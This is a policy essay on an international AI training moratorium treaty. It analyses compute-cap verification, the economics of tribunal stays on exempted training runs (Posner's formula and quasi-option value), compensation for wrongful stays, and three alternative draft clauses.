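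A FLOP cap is harder to verify than a stop because a meter measures energy, and the developer can change how much energy each operation needs by using less precise numbers or a lower voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing an electricity record could leave undetected. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the developer had to accept further restrictions on how it ran its chips, the figure fell to 0.059 times in the strictest case.

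If the 0.059 figure also held for newer chips, even that fraction of top speed would add up to 10²⁴ FLOP in two days on Run B's cluster and in 20 days on Run A's. These amounts are upper limits on what the meter might miss, not amounts anyone has hidden in a real run.

A simpler check is to limit time instead of FLOP. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours, so an order to switch Run B off after 14 hours would keep it within that total. The check would need only a clock and a switch, but at 40% utilisation the developer would get only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The order would also have to fix the number format, since chips perform less precise operations faster.

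All of these checks assume that the inspectors know where the chips are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved run at a known site would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who can question staff and examine the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that known sites are manageable but consider hidden ones the weakest part of any agreement. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Run A's cluster) but may miss smaller ones. A developer under a stop order could move a checkpoint to a smaller hidden site and finish the run there more slowly, so the inspectors also need to know where the checkpoints are.

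### Which condition suits Run A and which suits Run B

Run A is too short for a cap or a series of tests, because it would end almost as soon as evaluators reported on one checkpoint. Training to the end under seal suits it best. The model would probably resemble ones anyone can already download, the developer could use its chips again after 6 days, and deleting the weights would waste only $3.5 million. The developer should wait for the ruling before starting any later stage in which the model uses tools.

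This works only if inspectors are in the building and watching the network before the run starts. An exemption can require that in advance, but a tribunal can hardly arrange it within 6 days of a complaint. If nobody has arranged it, Run A should be limited to preparation until the tribunal has done a first review of the challenge.

Run B needs a stricter order because a sealed model of 500 times the cap would be worth much more to a thief. A tribunal could let it train to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, pause it, and decide whether it may continue. If the challenger and the tribunal kept to the five days of the French asylum procedure, the pause would last about three and a half days and cost at most $21 million. If the tribunal let the run continue, training would proceed in steps of 10²⁵ FLOP and stop automatically whenever the evaluators had not cleared the last checkpoint. Every checkpoint would stay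 under seal from the first day.

If Run B finished before the final ruling, the developer would have to keep the model unused until then. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days would be too short, because it would end between day 206 and day 236, long before an international court would normally give judgment.

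## Weighing a stay against letting the run proceed, with a worked example

Seals, tests and FLOP limits make a wrong interim decision less costly, but a tribunal that receives a request to stop Run B still has to decide whether training may start. It decides before it has heard the full case, so it may hold up a valid run or let an invalid one go ahead. American lawyers face the same problem with preliminary injunctions, court orders that bind a party until the trial. John Leubsdorf, a law professor, argued in 1978 that judges should try to minimise the irreparable losses that such hurried decisions cause, and Bray (2026) still cites his article in the debate about them. A federal appeals judge, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the idea into a formula. For a training run it reads:

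order a stay if p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the challenge succeeds, H is the lasting harm if a wrongly approved run goes ahead, and C is the loss from delaying a rightly approved one. The left side is the expected loss from refusing the stay, because a refusal does damage only if the exemption turns out to be invalid. The right side is the expected loss from ordering it. A stay is therefore justified when H exceeds C × (1 − p) ÷ p. At a 50% chance of success, H has to exceed C. At 10% it has to exceed nine times C, and at 1%, 99 times C.

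Both H and C include only what the final judgment cannot repair. Weights that the developer can reliably delete add little to H, but stolen copies add a great deal.

Posner's case concerned Hospital Products, a maker of surgical staplers that had dropped its American distributor. The distributor obtained an injunction that kept the contract going until the trial, and two of the three appeal judges upheld it. Posner presented the formula as a summary of what courts already did, and his court, the Seventh Circuit, had applied the same reasoning in words two years earlier. He admitted that judges usually cannot put numbers on its terms, and he did not try. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ranged from $10 million to almost $30 million, and he concluded only that the threatened loss was probably substantial.

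Judge Swygert, who dissented, thought that a formula could help in negligence cases but that a judge considering an injunction needs more flexibility. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will wrote that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional tests, and that critics said the formula virtually abolished trial judges' usual discretion.

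American courts today would not use this formula to decide whether to stop a training run. Since *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court has required anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm. A challenger with a 10% chance of success would be denied an injunction however great the danger, but could get one under the formula if H were large enough. A drafter who wants judges to act on small chances of great harm therefore has to write the formula into the treaty.

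### The figures for Run B and Run A

At the assumed price of $2.50 an hour, a 28-day stay of Run B costs up to $168 million. If the tribunal gives the challenge a 10% chance, it should order the stay only if H exceeds about $1.5 billion. At a 1% chance, the threshold rises to about $16.6 billion. The table shows the threshold for stays of different lengths, assuming the chips stand idle throughout.

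| Stay | C | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B, 5 days | $30 million | $3.0 billion | $270 million | $30 million |
| Run B, 28 days | $168 million | $16.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $168 million |
| Run B, 100 days | $600 million | $59.4 billion | $5.4 billion | $600 million |
| Run A, 5 days | $3 million | $297 million | $27 million | $3 million |
| Run A, 28 days | $16.8 million | $1.7 billion | $151 million | $16.8 million |
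| Run A, developer gives up its booking | $3.5 million | $347 million | $32 million | $3.5 million |

The thresholds are proportional to the price of chips. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), one index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At 10%, the threshold for a 28-day stay of Run B is about $1.7 billion at the rental index price and $2.1 billion at the advertised price. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the H100 cost $6.62 an hour in late 2023, which would have put the threshold at $4 billion. A tribunal should therefore use the price in the applicant's contract and not write a dollar threshold into its rules.

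A faster review lowers C. If the tribunal can rule in 5 days instead of 28, it is justified in stopping Run B once H exceeds $270 million, even if the challenge has only a 10% chance of success. Speed makes the stay cheaper for a developer who turns out to be right and easier to obtain for a challenger with a serious case. The US federal rules reproduced in Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs* allow a judge to save time by bringing the full trial forward and combining it with the injunction hearing, so that nobody has to present the evidence twice. A treaty tribunal that did this would need one ruling on Run B where it might otherwise need two.

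Run A's thresholds are a tenth of Run B's because its cluster is a tenth of the size. If Run A's developer gives up its booking to limit the loss to $3.5 million, it might struggle to get the chips back. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026. When chips are that scarce, a developer that keeps its chips during a stay could probably let somebody else use them, which would also lower C. If Run B's developer recovers three quarters of the chips' value, the threshold for a 28-day stay at 10% falls from $1.5 billion to $378 million.

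These lower thresholds do not mean that Run A deserves a stay more often, because Run B uses 250 times as many FLOP and its H is probably far larger. If lasting harm grew in proportion to FLOP, which is only a guess, the case for a stay of the same length would be 25 times as strong for Run B as for Run A.

### What the tribunal does not know

The formula needs an estimate of H, and challengers worry most about a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, an invented figure equal to less than a tenth of annual world output. At p = 10%, the tribunal should stop Run B for 28 days if an invalid run has more than about a 1 in 6,600 chance of causing the catastrophe. At p = 1%, the chance has to exceed about 1 in 600. For Run A at p = 10%, the threshold is about 1 in 66,000. Nobody knows which of these chances is closest to the true one for a model that does not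 exist yet.

An even larger H makes the formula useless for deciding whether to grant a stay. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments halt the development of superintelligence. They are discussing AI development as a whole, but a challenger could make a similar argument about Run B. If a judge treats extinction as an unlimited loss, any chance above zero justifies a stay, and every challenge stops the run it targets. The parties did not intend this when they agreed to allow exemptions. The formula still helps a tribunal see what it would have to believe to grant or refuse a stay, and ask each side which of those beliefs its evidence supports.

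The chance of success, p, is just as uncertain when the challenge arrives, because no such challenge has ever taken place. The closest figures come from a very different kind of dispute, American bid protests, of which the GAO upheld 16% in one year and 31% the year before. H would have to exceed $882 million to justify a 28-day stay of Run B if p were 16%, or $374 million if p were 31%.

Small errors in p matter most when p is low. If a judge raises the estimate from 1% to 2%, the threshold for Run B falls from $16.6 billion to $8.2 billion. No judge can reliably tell a 1% case from a 2% case after a few days, which leaves room for bias. *The Law of Vibes* (Cogdill, 2024) argues that the standard for preliminary injunctions should minimise the effect of judges' biases, and notes that American litigants pick courts where they expect a sympathetic judge. States would appoint the judges of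 a treaty tribunal and might likewise expect some of them to be sympathetic. Choosing the judge by lot for each request would at least prevent the challenger from choosing.

The applicant will add that the agency has already examined the run and judged it safe. The agency's approval is evidence about both p and H, but its weight depends on how the agency reached it. If the technical staff tested the developer's security and the Council agreed unanimously, p should be low. If ten states outvoted five after a short debate, the approval is weak evidence of safety. A tribunal that always deferred to the agency would set p at zero and never order a stay, so the right to request one would be useless. The agency's decision that the run should happen at all is also little guide to whether it can wait four weeks.

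A challenge can succeed even if the run is not dangerous. For example, the tribunal may annul an exemption because the agency failed to notify one of the parties, a mistake that may cause almost no harm. H must therefore be the harm expected from the specific defect alleged. A challenger with a procedural argument may have a p of 80% and still not deserve a stay.

C also includes the harm caused by delay, not just the price of chips. In the earlier example of a medical model that would save 1,000 lives a year, a 28-day delay would lead to 77 deaths. At an assumed $10 million per life, those deaths raise C for Run B from $168 million to $938 million, and the threshold at 10% rises to $8.4 billion. If the applicant can prove that the stay would cause those deaths, they should count as fully as the danger of letting the run proceed.

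### The value of waiting

The formula treats a stay only as a loss to the applicant, but the tribunal also learns something while it waits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why this matters when one choice is irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could convert to farmland. If the government preserves the forest now, it can still convert it later, but if it converts the forest and then discovers that it contained valuable genetic material, it cannot reverse the decision. The usual comparison of expected values ignores this difference. The government should instead compare converting now with waiting and then making the better choice.

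A training run has the same structure, since a developer can start a run later but cannot undo a finished one. Suppose that p is 10% for Run B and H is $1 billion, which is below the $1.5 billion threshold. If the tribunal refuses a stay, the expected loss is $100 million. If it stops the run for 28 days and then rules correctly, the expected loss is $151 million, so the formula favours letting the run proceed. Now suppose that a first review could establish within 5 days whether the exemption is valid. The expected loss from waiting is then 90% of $30 million, or $27 million, which is $73 million less than the expected loss from letting the run proceed. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value.

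A real review would be less reliable. If it recognised only half of the invalid exemptions, the tribunal would wrongly release the rest, and the expected loss would be $77 million, which is still less than $100 million. In this example the 5-day wait reduces the expected loss as long as the review catches more than 27% of the invalid exemptions and doesn't hold up valid ones for more than the 5 days. The general rule is to multiply the left side of the formula by the share of invalid exemptions that the review is likely to catch. A stay that ends without any review prevents almost nothing, so the share is zero and the delay is a pure loss.

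The argument works only if waiting produces information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. This assumption fits part of a dispute about training, because while the chips are idle the tribunal can find out whether a medical carveout covers the run, how secure the data centre is and what the agency examined. But to learn what the model can do, the developer has to train it at least as far as the first checkpoint that evaluators can test. A tribunal should therefore stop the run completely only for questions it can answer during the stop, and use a FLOP limit or tests for questions that require training.

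The applicant can use the same argument against a stay if waiting also causes irreversible harm. OECD makes this point about climate policy: governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. Delaying a medical model during an epidemic is a similar case. OECD also reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than putting a proper price on the forest's global benefits. For training runs too, a tribunal would probably gain more from a better estimate of H than from refining the calculation.

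### The case for each default

Until a judge has estimated the possible losses, the default rule determines whether a run may proceed. A government that wants challenges to suspend exemptions can argue that suspension limits the loss. Five days of Run B cost $30 million, whereas nobody can put an upper limit on the harm from a stolen or dangerous model. For a run as short as Run A, the default often decides the whole case.

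The objection to this rule is that it also delays valid runs. Suppose the agency grants 20 exemptions the size of Run B in a year, states challenge all of them, and two turn out to be invalid. Suspending each run for 5 days costs $600 million in total, of which $540 million falls on valid runs. The rule therefore costs the other developers $270 million for each invalid exemption it stops, which equals the threshold in the table. That is a reasonable price if an invalid run of this size would do billions of dollars of harm, but a poor one if the typical defect is a missing signature. The loss is also capped only if the suspension ends on a fixed date, unlike the one at the WTO.

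Opponents of automatic suspension can argue that whoever wants to stop a lawful activity should have to give a judge a reason, since the agency has examined the run and the challenger has not. They can also point to the stapler case, where the manufacturer dismissed its staff after the trial court's first temporary order and was in receivership within a week. Judge Swygert, dissenting, thought the injunction might have helped to destroy a company whose value no deposit could measure. A hospital consortium with one project and a few months' money could fail in the same way during a long stay.

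The challenger can object that letting the run proceed by default puts the burden on the party without the evidence. That default is fair only if the agency sends the file to the other parties with its decision, so that a challenger can give a reason for a stay on the first day. It also assumes that a judge is available at once.

Run B would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 5 days. Meta used more than twice as much to train Llama 3.1-405B and published the weights. If the tribunal can rule within 5 days, letting Run B start therefore adds little to the danger, provided that the inspectors control the checkpoints. If the tribunal needs two months, as the International Court of Justice did for the Danish bridge and the pulp mills, the partial model will have used more training compute than any open-weight model whose training compute is known, and this argument no longer holds. The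 choice of default therefore depends heavily on how fast the tribunal can rule.

Some states would challenge exemptions only to cause delay, which would also hurt serious challenges. If half of all challenges have no chance and the rest have a 10% chance, the average p is 5%, and a tribunal that cannot tell them apart should require an H of $3.2 billion before it stops Run B, twice as much as before. A first review within 48 hours could screen out the hopeless challenges. The treaty should also allow only one suspension for each exemption, because otherwise five allied states could file one after another and hold up the run for 140 days. A state that repeatedly files baseless challenges could lose the right to automatic suspension for a year.

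### Who pays for a wrong stay

In American courts, the party that asks for a preliminary injunction normally has to post security. The distributor in the stapler case posted a bond of $5 million. If the manufacturer had won at trial, it could have claimed its proven losses up to that amount. Posner treated the bond as a reason to think most of the harm to the manufacturer was repairable. In the formula, security therefore lowers C for the developer. If a deposit covers the full $168 million, the developer is left only with losses that money cannot replace. But the chips will still have stood idle, so a tribunal that counts losses to everybody should leave C as it is.

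Requiring security also lets the tribunal rely on the challenger's estimates when it cannot make its own. A state that deposits $168 million to stop Run B loses the money if the challenge fails, so by the same rule the deposit is worthwhile only if the state estimates that p × H exceeds (1 − p) × $168 million. The deposit therefore separates governments that believe the danger is real from those that are bluffing. This does not work if the challenger gains from the delay itself. For example, a state whose own developer would earn $200 million from a four-week lead would post the deposit even if it was certain to lose.

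States usually resist posting security, and not only because of the money. A finance ministry may need its parliament's approval to put up $168 million, which it is unlikely to get in two days. Governments also dislike letting a tribunal put a price on their sovereign decisions. The US federal rule that requires security exempts the US government. A state that enforces the moratorium protects every other party, so it will ask why it alone should carry the risk. If the deposit is too large, it may not use the tribunal at all. Finke expects states to break an agreement more readily if it leaves them too little control over their own affairs. Under the MIRI draft, a state does not have to post a deposit before using cyber sabotage as a Protective Action.

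A compensation fund avoids these objections. The simplest way to finance it is a levy on exempt runs. A levy of 1% of the computing cost would bring in about $8.8 million from Run B, so the fund would run out if the tribunal wrongly stopped more than 1 such run in 19 for 28 days. It could pay for wrongful 5-day suspensions of more than one run in four. The fund should pay perhaps three quarters of the loss, because a developer who expects full compensation has no reason to find other work for the chips. Members of the Executive Council, whose contributions already finance the agency under the MIRI draft, could cover a shortfall.

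The cheapest arrangement is to let the applicant bear the loss, a risk Tesla took when it built its factory before it had final approval. An exemption lets its holder do something that everybody else may not, so it is reasonable to make the holder wait a short time. Developers can plan for a fixed standstill, but a small developer may not survive a stay of unknown length. A sensible division would leave losses from the fixed waiting period with the applicant, charge losses from longer wrongful stays to the fund, and make a challenger pay only if the tribunal finds that it abused the procedure.

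### Three alternative clauses

Each clause below uses a different default. All of them assume a permanent Panel of judges and a treaty that defines a run to include all training that starts from the same weights, so that a developer can't evade them by splitting a run. The first briefly suspends every challenged exemption.

> An exemption takes effect ten days after the Agency notifies all Parties of it. If a Party challenges it within those ten days, the exemption is automatically suspended, and nobody may start the run while the suspension lasts. The suspension lapses five days after the first challenge unless the Panel extends it, which it may do once, by up to 28 days. The Director-General may end the suspension if the delay endangers human life.

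If the rival files on the day of the notice, the five-day suspension ends during the standstill, and the developer loses no further time unless the Panel extends the suspension. A rival that wants to cause delay will file on the tenth day. The run then starts on day 15 at the latest, or on day 43 if the Panel grants the full extension. The developer could therefore face up to 33 idle days beyond the planned standstill, which would cost up to $19.8 million for Run A and $198 million for Run B.

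Another drafter might prefer that the run start immediately and that a single judge be able to stop it.

> *Stop on request.* A challenge does not suspend an exemption. At a Party's request, the duty judge may order a developer to stop a run or not to start it, and must decide within 48 hours. The order lapses after 14 days unless the Panel hears both sides and renews it. The Panel may renew it once, for up to 28 days. The Director-General may lift the order if the delay endangers human life. If the Panel annuls the exemption, the developer surrenders the model's weights and every model trained on its output, without compensation.

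If the rival files as Run A starts and the judge takes the full 48 hours, the run will be about a third complete and still below the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the rival takes three days to learn of the run, it will be 86% complete when the order comes. On 100,000 chips, Run A would finish in 14 hours, before any order. Run B would reach 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 48 hours, a little more than gpt-oss-120B. This clause therefore suits long runs much better than short ones, and works for short runs only if the agency notifies the other parties before training starts.

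The last clause uses a different default for large and small runs.

> A challenge does not suspend the exemption for a run of up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a larger run is challenged, it must pause when it reaches that total, or at once if it has already passed it. The pause ends five days after the challenge unless the Panel extends it, which it may do only once and to no more than 28 days after the challenge. Inspectors seal the weights and checkpoints of every challenged run until the Panel decides the challenge or 60 days after the run ends, whichever comes first. The Executive Council may lift a pause by a two-thirds majority, not counting the votes of the applicant's and the challenger's governments.

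Under this clause, Run A finishes on day 6 without a pause. Its weights stay sealed until day 66 at the latest, while the chips do other work. Run B pauses after 35 hours, and the pause costs $21 million if it lapses on day 5 and up to $159 million if the Panel extends it to day 28. The seal still requires inspectors at the data centre from the start.

The table counts days from the agency's notice to the parties. It assumes that the rival files on the day of the notice and that the developer starts as soon as the clause allows. The longest order is the longest delay that the clause permits.

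| Clause | Run A ends, no order | Run A ends, longest order | Run B ends, no order | Run B ends, longest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Day 16 | Day 39 | Day 156 | Day 179 |
| Stop on request | Day 6 | Day 48, after a stop at 34% | Day 146 | Day 188, after a stop at 1% |
| Pause by size | Day 6, sealed | Day 6, sealed | Day 150 | Day 173 |

All three orders can run out before the Panel decides the case, so the applicant's government still has a reason to slow the Panel down. A drafter could let the Panel extend an order once more if it finds that the applicant caused the delay.

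The override needs as much care as the default. A government that regards a run as vital and cannot lift a stay has few lawful alternatives. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, and must give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. Finke recommends four months' notice, still much longer than any of the stays above. An emergency override gives such a government a reason to remain in the treaty. But the Council in Scher and colleagues' draft initially has only two members. If one challenges the other's run, the clause on pauses by size excludes both votes and nobody can lift the pause. For a Council that small, the drafter would have to give the override to the Director-General, as the other two clauses do.
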